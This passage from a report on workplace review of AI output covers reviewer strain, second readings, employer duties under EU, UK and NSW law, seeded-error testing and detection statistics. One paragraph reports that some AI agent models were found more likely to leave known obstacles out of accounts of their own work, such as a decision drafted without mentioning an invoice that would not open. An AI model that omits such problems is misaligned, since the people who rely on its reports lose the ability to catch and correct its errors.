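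No trial seems to have tested whether meditation, breathing exercises or stress training helps people catch errors in AI output. In the closest experiment, reported in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who trusted an AI adviser highly did no calming exercise but had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. The wait made their reliance on the AI more appropriate and their decisions more accurate. A team that mainly wants better decisions therefore has more reason to try a pause during the review than meditation before it.

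Calming exercises could still plausibly help. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research in which acute stress narrows attention and weakens working memory, although moderate stress can improve performance. An exercise might therefore help an overwhelmed reviewer but do little for a slightly tense one. It could even make a reviewer less suspicious. A useful trial would have to count both the errors people miss and the sound drafts they reject.

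### Loneliness, managers and check-ins

The Berkeley researchers proposed human grounding because people who turn to AI all day may talk less with one another. Some evidence links strain from AI to loneliness. In *The dark side of GenAI in the workplace*, Liu, Qu and Zhang (2026) surveyed 290 Taiwanese schoolteachers who used ChatGPT. Teachers who found it harder to learn and keep up with the tool tended to be lonelier at work (a correlation of 0.52), and lonelier teachers tended to report putting less effort into their work (−0.32).

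Like the survey of employees in Kunming, this one was done only once, in late 2023, so it can't show that AI causes loneliness. The teachers also answered questions about learning to use ChatGPT and fear for their jobs, but none about the strain of checking its answers.

Support from managers had mixed results in the Taiwanese survey, which asked teachers whether their leader set out a clear vision, encouraged new ways of thinking and could coach them. Among teachers who rated their leader highly, loneliness was less strongly linked to low effort, but the link between AI-related stress and loneliness was no weaker. An inspiring manager may therefore help lonely people keep working without making them less lonely.

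A study of resilience training for recruits, reported by Medical Xpress (2018), also suggests that leadership may matter. The training seemed to have little effect, and recruits who received it seemed to feel more stigmatised afterwards. Recruits with and without the training already rated their leaders and their units' cohesion highly, which the researchers suggest may explain why it added so little. They think organisations might do better to improve leadership and cohesion than to look for a single programme that solves everything, though they did not test better leadership against the training.

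Regular check-ins are therefore a reasonable precaution, though no direct evidence supports them. A team could meet for 15 minutes twice a week, with AI tools closed. Each person describes one case that was hard or worrying and says whether their workload is manageable. If it isn't, the manager has to change something, for example by giving that person fewer drafts the next day. The meeting no longer serves its purpose if people only report how many drafts they have cleared, or if it is cancelled whenever the queue is long.

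### When a second person helps

Talking to a colleague may make a difficult case less stressful, but it improves the decision only if the colleague adds something. Suppose two reviewers on the insurance team each miss 20% of wrong drafts, and the team looks again whenever either of them objects. The share of wrong drafts that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where *m* is the share that each reviewer misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If they judge independently, *r* is 0 and both miss only 4%. If the second reviewer simply follows the first, *r* is 1 and both miss 20%, so the second reading has achieved nothing. With an *r* of 0.5, both miss 12%.

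Two people who have read the same AI answer may make the same mistake even if they never speak, so the second reviewer should judge the case before seeing either the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. Even then, similar training may lead both to overlook the same problem, so *r* will rarely be 0.

The benefit also depends on how good the second opinion is. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 people decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each person saw an AI system's answers, which were right for 15 of the 20 reviews. Some also saw the answer of another person who had judged the review without the AI. These second opinions made people more likely to reject the AI's answers, both wrong and right. Accuracy didn't change significantly, and decisions took longer.

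Some of the second opinions were poor. One group of advisers agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews. The AI was right 75% of the time and there were only two possible answers, so those advisers were right at most 55% of the time, little better than chance. An experienced colleague should do better. In another experiment with 516 people, the effects were similar whether the researchers said a second opinion came from a person or another AI system, so its content mattered more than its source.

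In a third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. This is weaker evidence, because people who choose to ask may differ from those who don't. The result fits the common-sense practice of consulting a colleague about doubtful cases instead of every case.

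Giving 30 drafts a day a second six-minute reading would take the insurance team 180 minutes, enough time for 30 first readings. Second readings therefore suit cases where a mistake would do serious harm. If the first reviewer asks for a second reading only when in doubt, the team will miss errors in drafts that reviewer feels sure about, so it should choose some of these serious cases at random. It should also treat a disagreement as a reason to look again, since two readers will object to sound drafts more often than one reader would.

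Someone who wants to talk through a hard case should give a colleague the documents and the question but not the answer. Asking "Was this policy still in force on 12 March?" requires the colleague to look, while "The AI refused this and I think it's right, can you check?" encourages them to agree. The two can then compare verdicts. If they agree even on drafts that later prove wrong, that suggests copying or a shared blind spot, as it does when reviewers' first verdicts match the AI's on such drafts.

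### The objection to calming exercises

The most serious objection is that these exercises make workers responsible for a problem their employer created. If a reviewer has 100 drafts to check but time for only 50, a breathing exercise doesn't reduce the workload. Tony LaMontagne, who studies work and health at Deakin University in Australia, told the New York Times that people who remain stressed after a programme may blame themselves. An exercise can also become one more task. Many participants in the app trial said that lack of time made it hard to keep up.

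Workers seem to want different working conditions. *Workplace health benefits don't move the needle on improving employee happiness* (Mikhail, 2024) reports a 2023 survey by Gallup and Bentley University in which the most popular well-being policies were limits on work outside normal hours, a four-day week and mental health days. Fleming likewise advises employers who are serious about well-being to focus on working practices such as schedules, pay and performance reviews.

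This objection is strongest when an employer offers exercises instead of a manageable workload, which is the employer's responsibility. Still, some people find meditation helpful, and an app costs little. An employer can reasonably offer it once the workload is under control, as long as it is voluntary and done in paid time. If a reviewer practises for ten minutes a day, the employer should lower the reviewer's limit by about two drafts so that they don't have to read faster to make up the time.

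People also need alternatives to mindfulness, such as exercise, a quiet room or an ordinary break. Vainre and her colleagues found no good evidence that mindfulness improves work more than other programmes, and warn that it causes some people distress or physical discomfort. Anyone who feels worse should be able to stop without telling a manager why, and managers should not see who uses the app or how often.

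A team also shouldn't count a meditation course as protection against AI errors, or raise anyone's review limit because they have taken one. If a reviewer says there are too many drafts and the employer offers only a meditation app subscription, the employer is using meditation as a substitute for fixing the workload.

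## What the employer must provide: time, authority, training and legal duties

Reviewers can follow the routines in this report only if their employer supports them. Someone who judges a case before seeing the AI's answer needs paid time to do so, the authority to reject the answer if it is wrong, training in how the system fails, and targets that allow for slower work. Without these, reviewers will drop the routines or follow them without real attention. The law requires employers to provide some of this support, but several of the most relevant rules do not apply yet.

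### Four things reviewers can't provide for themselves

Employers need to schedule time for review, or other work will fill it. If the insurance team's manager raises the daily number from 50 drafts to 70 but leaves 300 minutes for reviewing, the average falls from six minutes per draft to just over four. Reviewers can't make up the lost time by trying harder, only by working unpaid. Employers can easily overlook review time when they buy an AI tool. If four people each spend an hour a day checking output, checking takes 20 hours a week, about half of a full-time job.

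Reviewers need the authority to stop the system as well as to reject single drafts. Suppose a reviewer finds that three refusals in a row ignored the grace period for late payments. If they can only reject drafts one at a time, the AI will keep producing more, and some will go to colleagues who don't know about the fault. The reviewer should be able to halt that kind of draft at once and explain afterwards. If they need permission from a manager who is in meetings all day, most people will probably carry on reviewing drafts without halting them.

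Training should cover the mistakes the system has made in the firm's own work, such as overlooking grace periods, and let people practise finding them. A general course on using AI won't include these. Written warnings are not enough, since participants in the emissions experiment missed most of the figures that broke rules printed on every screen. That experiment did not test whether practice helps, so the case for it rests on common sense.

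Targets can undermine the employer's other measures. A well-trained reviewer with enough time will still hurry if a bonus depends on the number of drafts cleared. A target for rejections would be no better, because people could meet it by rejecting sound drafts. Managers can still look at how long reviews take if they use the figures to find overloaded staff rather than to rank people.

### The moral crumple zone

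When a reviewer without enough time, authority or training misses an error, colleagues and customers may still blame the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes this pattern in accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

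One of her main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but it later emerged that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. In Elish's account, the operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it.

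The operators made mistakes, which Elish does not deny, but she objects to explanations that leave out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

Official procedures can also make the operator take the blame. Elish explains that, under certification standards for aircraft, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot is considered to have failed. An office can do the same by accident. If the supplier promises only drafts and an employee approves each one, the employee is officially responsible for every error that reaches a customer.

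Elish selected a few well-known accidents and studied public blame, not legal liability, so her work can't show how often operators are blamed. She also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer instead. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

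That suggests that before deciding who is at fault for a serious error, managers should find out how many drafts the reviewer had that day, what the screen showed, whether the reviewer could have stopped the decision, and what training they had received. A reviewer who had all the necessary support but didn't open the file may still deserve criticism.

### BCG's advice to leaders

The researchers behind BCG's brain fry survey made five recommendations to leaders, which Irving Wladawsky-Berger quotes in a blog post. The survey contains some related evidence for three of them, as his post and Search Engine Journal report:

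| Recommendation | What it means for an employer | Evidence from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign jobs for people and AI together | Limit how many AI agents one person supervises | Continuous monitoring of AI tools was the most tiring kind of use, and productivity ratings were lower among people using more than three tools than among those using three |
| Set clear expectations about workload | Explain whether AI is meant to free time or increase output | Mental fatigue was 12% higher among people who felt their employer expected more of them because of AI |
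| Measure impact instead of activity | Judge results, and don't immediately refill the time that AI frees | None |
| Teach people to manage AI work | Train them to define problems, plan analyses and set priorities | Mental fatigue was 15% lower among people whose managers took time to answer their questions about AI |
| Treat attention as scarce | Monitor mental load and treat fatigue from AI as a workplace risk | None |

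BCG did not test any of the five by introducing it in some teams and comparing those teams with others. The evidence in all three rows is correlational, so it can't show that following the advice would help. The Decoder adds that brain fry may be a temporary effect of learning new tools.

Limiting the number of agents per person is the most practical of these recommendations. Bedard and her colleagues compare it to the limits companies set on how many people report to one manager, but the passage Wladawsky-Berger quotes gives no number. A team could start with one agent per person, which is how most users of OpenAI's Codex already work, and allow a second only if people still have time to review everything the first produces.

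Monitoring mental load needs more care, because workers may reasonably see it as surveillance. Asking the whole team a short anonymous question each week would show whether fatigue is rising without recording who is tired.

BCG's *AI at Work* (June 2026), a later survey of 11,749 people in 14 markets, suggests that many employers have yet to set clear expectations. Among regular AI users in non-managerial office jobs, 42% said that AI saved them at least a working day a week, but 66% received limited or no guidance on what to do with the time. Of all respondents, 52% said they spent more time reviewing and correcting AI output, and only 36% felt properly trained.

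These are people's own estimates, and they may not have subtracted the time spent checking. Still, the lack of guidance matters, because the Berkeley researchers found that people tend to fill freed time with more work. If AI saves someone eight hours a week and checking its output takes three, the employer should decide with that person how to use the other five, such as for difficult cases, training or a shorter day. None of the five "imperatives" for chief executives at the end of the June report is a limit on agents per person.

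### Change the work before training the person

Safety specialists generally try to remove a hazard before they train people to cope with it. For example, a factory puts a guard on a saw before it trains workers to use the saw carefully. The same order makes sense for AI review, because training may help a reviewer notice a missed grace period but can't enable them to do six minutes of reading in three. A lower limit on each reviewer's workload also helps everyone on the team, including people who are new or tired.

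*Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, the 2026 review of workplace hazards from AI, lists both kinds of measure. To reduce overload, it recommends assessing workloads, varying tasks, giving people breaks and designing systems that don't flood them with information, as well as training. It also notes that employers can program the software that assigns work to keep workloads healthy. The review does not rank these measures, so the order comes from general safety practice.

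The evidence for all of them is thin. Fewer than half of the 216 sources in the review proposed any way to control the hazards, and almost none of the proposals had been tested empirically. Most of the sources also predate the wide use of AI agents.

For the insurance team, changing the work first would mean fixing the fault that keeps causing the same error and no longer generating drafts that nobody needs. The manager would then set the daily limit and have the software enforce it. Training would cover the remaining errors, and individual help such as a meditation app would come last. The review also recommends involving workers in the design of AI systems, and the staff who check drafts are often the first to know which ones are pointless.

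### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main rules on human oversight cover high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design each one so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

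Article 26 applies to deployers, meaning employers and others who use a high-risk system. They must follow its instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and, before using it in the workplace, inform workers and their representatives.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. National Law Review reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

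The Act already requires a much wider group of employers, those that use AI systems, to take measures to support the *AI literacy* of staff who work with these systems, meaning their ability to use AI with an understanding of its risks. It doesn't require a test or a set number of hours. A session on the system's known mistakes, with a record of who attended, would be a sensible start.

After 2027, an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants will probably have duties under Article 26, but one whose staff only use it to draft letters or summarise meetings probably will not. The insurance team's position is less clear, because the list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention claims.

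Article 26 doesn't define "necessary" competence or mention performance targets. "Support" could include enough time to review properly, but the article sets no minimum time for each case.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

UK law treats a decision differently if a person played a real part in it. The rules are in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, and took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The official text as amended, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and as significant if it has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way.

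An organisation that makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means must inform the person and let them make their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. If the decision uses sensitive information such as health data, the organisation also needs the person's explicit consent, unless the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law.

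A refusal to pay for urgent treatment is probably a significant decision, and it may well rely on health data. If a reviewer only glances at the AI's draft before approving it, the insurer may have unintentionally made a solely automated decision, possibly an unlawful one.

The articles don't define "meaningful". Anyone assessing a decision must consider how far it relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). Employers should check for a final version before relying on the draft.

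The regulator's earlier advice is more concrete, although it predates the current articles. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), reviewers should have the authority to override the AI and be confident that nobody will penalise them for doing so. If they routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, so checking refusals the day after customers receive them would not be enough.

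Firms may misjudge whether their decisions count as solely automated. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output. In another survey, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported making solely automated decisions. Neither figure measures how carefully people check. If many of the checks are a formality, more firms are making solely automated decisions than the 1% that reported it.

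These articles protect the person affected by the decision and don't give the reviewer a right to more time. But a firm that relies on human involvement to stay outside the rules has a good reason to provide that time.

### Workload rules in New South Wales

A new law in New South Wales aims to protect workers themselves. Mallesons' *New AI-related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* describes the state as the first in Australia to specifically regulate safety risks from AI at work. Businesses must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their digital work systems don't put workers' health and safety at risk, according to a summary by the regulator, SafeWork NSW, titled *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. A digital work system is any algorithm, AI, automation or online platform, so the duty would cover software that distributes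 drafts among reviewers.

A new section, 21A, covers how digital work systems allocate work. The version of NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) that the lower house passed requires businesses to consider whether the allocation leads to excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or monitoring, or to unlawful discrimination. Parliament later amended the bill, but LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* lists the same four risks in its account of the Act.

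The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but its main duties had not started by April. They begin on a date set by proclamation, after SafeWork NSW publishes guidelines on how safety permit holders (usually union officials) may inspect these systems. Employers in the state should check whether the duties have started.

The Act doesn't specify how many drafts would be excessive, and what is "reasonably practicable" depends on the business. According to LSJ, compliance will probably depend partly on whether an employer can explain how its system allocates work in practice. An employer could prepare by writing down how many items the system assigns to each person, how the firm chose that number, and what a manager does when someone reports being overloaded.

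### A one-page policy for a small firm

None of these laws clearly covers time, authority, training and targets together. The policy below covers all four, and a small firm could adopt it without new software. Its figures are starting points that no study has tested. A firm that uses AI to make decisions about people should also get legal advice.

| Need | Rule |
|---|---|
| Time | Checking AI output is paid work with its own hours in the schedule. Nobody receives more than they can check carefully in those hours. |
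| Time | Each person runs one AI agent at a time unless they and their manager agree on more. |
| Time | When AI saves time, the manager and the employee decide together how to use it. Checking comes first. |
| Authority | Any reviewer may reject an output, put it on hold or stop the AI system without asking first. A manager looks into the problem within one working day. |
| Authority | No decision that could seriously harm someone takes effect until a reviewer has read the original documents and decided. |
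| Training | Before reviewing alone, each person spends two hours on mistakes the system has made here and practises on ten old cases, some of them wrong. |
| Training | The manager keeps a list of known mistakes and goes through it with reviewers every three months and whenever the system changes. |
| Targets | No bonus, ranking or warning depends on how many outputs a person approves or how fast. |
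| Targets | After a serious error, the manager first records what time, information, authority and training the reviewer had. Only then does anyone discuss the reviewer's performance. |

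## Testing whether reviewers still catch errors

An employer can provide time, authority, training and sensible targets and still not know whether its reviewers catch errors. The approval rate doesn't show this, because it counts both the sound drafts that reviewers passed and the wrong ones they missed. Many teams look at it anyway because the software already records it.

Suppose two reviewers on the insurance team each check 300 drafts, 12 of which are wrong. The first catches ten of the errors and rejects two sound drafts, while the second catches two errors and rejects ten sound drafts. Both approve 288 drafts, or 96%, although the first catches 83% of the errors and the second only 17%.

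Confidence is no better a guide, since most people who missed the planted defect in the programming experiment felt sure of their work. Complaints reveal some errors, but a customer who is overpaid is unlikely to complain. To measure the detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch), a team needs some cases with known answers.

### How airports test security officers

Real bombs are so rare that an airport can't judge its security officers by how many they find. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, a system that adds fake threats to real baggage scans and was used in the trial of session lengths. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button. If the threat was fake, a message appears at once and the officer inspects the scan again with the fake removed. If not, staff search the bag.

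*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million fake threats that a European airport showed to 728 security officers over four years. The fakes appeared in 2.9% of bags, and the officers knew the airport used them. Their scores on the fakes predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

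This is good evidence that planted errors can measure how well people find real ones, even when staff know about the test. But it comes from one airport and a purely visual task, and an earlier study that Buser and colleagues describe found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

Realism is a weak point of these tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had officers rate a sample of the fake threat images, and about a third contained visible flaws or unlikely scenes. Someone who learns to recognize the fakes could score well and still miss real threats.

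### Why people miss rare errors

Airports also insert fake threats because people miss a larger share of rare targets, as Baddeley and Colquhoun found with their rows of disks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As a team's AI tools improve, reviewers see fewer errors but may miss a larger share of them.

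The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that it persisted when researchers made people wait before answering, filmed them, or showed them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

Adding extra targets worked better. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which contained a T. About half of the students also did a version with 50 extra screens scattered among the others. Each extra screen contained a T, which was circled in red after the student answered. This raised the share of screens with a T to 25%, and students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens without raising more false alarms. The other students had their extra screens in a single burst,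 which helped about as much.

In a later experiment, students looked for both T and O. The benefit was larger for whichever letter appeared more often on the extra screens, so a team that plants only wrong dates may get better at spotting wrong dates but improve little at spotting other errors. The researchers concluded that the extra targets helped because people came to expect more targets, not because of feedback alone.

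Searching for a letter is much simpler than judging an insurance claim, and adding extra errors may also lead reviewers to flag correct work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. Drifting attention may be another cause of missed errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on rare and common targets and blamed mind wandering for most of the missed rare ones. If they are right, shorter sessions might help as much as extra errors.

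### How to plant errors safely

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that a team places among real AI outputs to see whether reviewers catch it. It should be a mistake the AI could plausibly have made. *Counting the Bandages* planted errors in short financial briefs, such as a figure from an earlier quarter, another company's figure or two swapped digits. The reviewer in that test was an AI model, so its scores don't apply to people, but the errors are useful examples because each has a believable cause. The insurance team might use a treatment date from a different claim or a grace period from an old version of the policy.

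Some test drafts should contain no error, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a clean copy of each scientific paper to count false alarms, and graded the errors in the other copies as subtle, clear or blatant. An office team can do the same on a small scale:

1. Choose closed cases whose correct outcome is no longer in doubt, and replace the names and claim numbers with invented ones.
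2. Put one error into each of 40 drafts, using the team's list of past mistakes. Leave another 40 drafts sound.
3. Ask an experienced person outside the review team to work through each case. If that person can't find the error in the file, the test is unfair. If the error is obvious without opening the file, the test is too easy.
4. Set up the software so that approving a test draft can't send a letter, make a payment or start another task. Try this with a harmless dummy draft first.
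5. Place the test drafts in the normal queue at random times over the month, in place of real ones, so that nobody has more to review.
6. Tell the reviewer the result as soon as he or she has entered a verdict.
7. At the end of each day, account for every test draft and take any that remain out of the queue.

If the software can't block a test draft from going out, the team should use a separate practice queue, even though people may try harder there. The team should never alter a real customer's case. To test how well people review AI-written code, it should plant errors in a copy of the project that is disconnected from the live system.

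Managers should tell staff beforehand that there will be tests, roughly how many, who will see the results and what the results will never be used for. They should not reveal which drafts are tests. Keeping the tests secret would probably add little, since the airport's scores were informative even though officers knew that fakes were being used. Staff who discovered a secret test might also reasonably stop trusting their managers.

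The insurance team reviews about 6,000 drafts in 20 working days, so 80 test drafts make up 1.3% of the total and take eight hours to review at six minutes each. That is enough to measure how well reviewers catch errors, but it will hardly change how common errors seem, because about 9% of the team's risky drafts are already wrong and the test adds only 40 errors.

### Errors that consist of something missing

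The seeded errors should include omissions, which are especially hard to notice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why with an example from legal drafting. A reviewer can look up an invented court case because its name is on the page, but nothing on the page points to a relevant case that the AI left out. The paper concludes that reviewers can find an omission only by redoing the work.

That is too pessimistic for routine documents, where reviewers can check a draft against a list of what it must mention. It is probably right about omissions that nobody thought to list.

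Omissions can also be more common than invented content. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found omissions in 3.45% of cases and invented content in 1.47%. A second AI system may not catch omissions either. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93 of the errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

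AI agents can also fail to report problems with their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing what they had done (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). For example, an agent that could not open a hospital invoice might draft a decision without mentioning the invoice.

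About ten of the 40 seeded errors could therefore be omissions. The team can delete the sentence about a late payment from a draft, or remove an agent's note that a file would not open. The original documents should still show what is missing. Omissions should be counted separately, because a team that catches 26 of 30 wrong statements but only two of ten omissions still has an overall detection rate of 70%.

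### What 28 out of 40 can tell a team

Catching 28 of 40 seeded errors gives a detection rate of 70%, but a different 40 errors might have given a different result. A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could matter. The Wilson formula, a standard method for percentages from small samples, is

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

where *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 40, the result is 0.68 ± 0.14, or about 55% to 82%.

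The insurance team based its daily limit on the assumption that a six-minute review catches 80% of errors. Catching 28 out of 40 errors is barely consistent with that rate, but it is too high for the 30% the team expected from a two-minute look, so reviewers are probably doing more than skimming.

Small changes are hard to detect from a single month. If the team catches 24 of the 40 errors the next month, its rate has dropped from 70% to 60%, but chance alone could easily produce that difference. With 40 errors a month, a change has to be about 20 points before it can be clearly distinguished from chance. Combining three months gives a more precise estimate, since 84 out of 120 is also 70% but has an interval of about 61% to 77%. However, a sudden decline then takes longer to show.

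The interval accounts only for chance variation. If the seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones, the true detection rate could be well below 55%. The team also has to keep the mix of easy and difficult errors similar from month to month, or the score may change even if the reviewers' performance hasn't.

### Why individual scores mislead

If 40 seeded errors a month are split among six reviewers, each reviewer gets about seven. Even if all six catch 70% of errors on average, at least one of them would catch three or fewer out of seven by chance in more than half of all months. A manager who sent the month's lowest scorer for retraining would often be choosing someone at random.

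Buser and colleagues calculated how many fake threats an airport needs to show each officer to compare them. *Reliability*, the share of the differences in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them, reached 0.7 after about 100 fake threats per officer, provided the images were hard enough. The researchers consider 0.7 enough for a first impression, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the officer.

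Reliability rises with the length of a test according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the airport's data:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the present reliability and *k* is how many times longer the new test is. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes a test almost four times as long, or about 385 fake threats. At seven a month, an insurance reviewer would need 14 months to reach 100 and more than four years to reach 385. The exact numbers depend on how much people differ, so they may not carry over to an office, but a month is far too short a period for scoring each person reliably.

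Easy tests make it harder to tell reviewers apart reliably. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared 333 screening officers' scores on odd and even days over seven months. Nearly everyone scored high, so the two sets of scores agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.33). For 74 officers who checked hold baggage with harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after only a month.

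Officers also differed in how often they raised an alarm when no fake threat was present, from 0% to 19% of the time in cabin baggage screening. An officer who flags more bags will catch more threats without being any better at recognizing them. The insurance team can detect this in its own reviewers by counting how often they flag the drafts without errors.

Each reviewer should still see their own results, because learning that they missed a grace period is useful whatever their score. The manager needs only the team's total and the kinds of error people missed.

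### A second reader who does not know the verdict

Seeded errors have known answers but are artificial. In blind re-review, a colleague judges a real draft without knowing what the first reviewer decided. But nobody knows for certain which of the real drafts are wrong.

The team draws a random sample from all the drafts it has reviewed, including rejected ones. A second reader receives the original documents and records a verdict before seeing the AI's draft, then compares the two and lists any errors. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person decides without knowing who gave which verdict. If a wrong decision has already gone out, the team corrects it and tells the customer.

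The team estimates the first reviewers' detection rate as the share of the second reader's confirmed errors that the first reviewers had also caught. In a random sample of 250 risky drafts, about 22 will be wrong, and a second reader who catches 80% of errors will find about 18. If the first reviewers had caught 14 of those 18, their estimated detection rate is 78%, with an interval of about 55% to 91%.

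The estimate is usually too high because both people tend to miss the same subtle errors. It also takes a lot of time to produce, since 250 second readings take 25 hours, about 4% of the team's monthly review time. A smaller sample can't give a useful rate, but it can still turn up real mistakes to use in the weekly review and the next set of seeded errors.

If reviewers catch most seeded errors but second readers keep finding real errors that the reviewers missed, the seeded errors are probably too easy to spot or too different from the real ones.

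### Measuring strain without spying on staff

A team can keep its detection rate up for a while by working harder, so it should also measure how demanding people find the work. It can use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), the questionnaire used in the hospital studies. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published it in 1988. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, where a higher number means they think they did worse. The simplest score is the average of the six ratings.

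The separate ratings are more useful than the average. Suppose a reviewer gives 75 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 80 for time pressure, 70 for effort, 40 for frustration and 30 for performance. The average is a moderate 50, partly because checking claims requires little physical effort. The 80 for time pressure suggests lowering the daily limit, while high mental demand with little time pressure would suggest a problem with the difficulty of the cases or the way the AI presents them. No score marks the point at which work becomes unsafe, so the team should compare its scores with its earlier ones.

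NASA-TLX measures how demanding a task is, not how tired the person is. An anonymous weekly question covers tiredness: "How mentally tired are you right now, from 0 to 10?" Reviewers can answer it at the start and end of the same session, to distinguish those who arrive tired (going from 6 to 7, for example) from those who tire during the session (going from 2 to 7). People would soon fill in a daily questionnaire without thinking.

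The students who read code with a chatbot showed that people don't always notice extra load, so the team should also look at time per item. The median is better than the average because one file left open over lunch can distort the average. A fall in time per item is more worrying if reviewers also catch fewer seeded errors.

All of these measures can turn into surveillance. If a manager ranks people by speed, some will leave files open to look careful, making the times useless. If admitting tiredness could affect their pay or contract, people will say they are fine. The software should report times only for the whole team, and answering the questions should be voluntary. In a team of six, even an anonymous answer may be easy to trace, so someone outside the team's management should collect the answers and pass on only the typical score. A reviewer who wants help can still speak to the manager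 directly.

### Cases done without AI

Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they no longer practise, so a team also needs to know whether this is happening to its reviewers. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. One measure of its quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Some clinics use AI software that highlights possible growths on the screen.

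*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, according to Becker's ASC's *AI use in colonoscopy may reduce clinician skills*. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, as HMP Global Learning Network reports.

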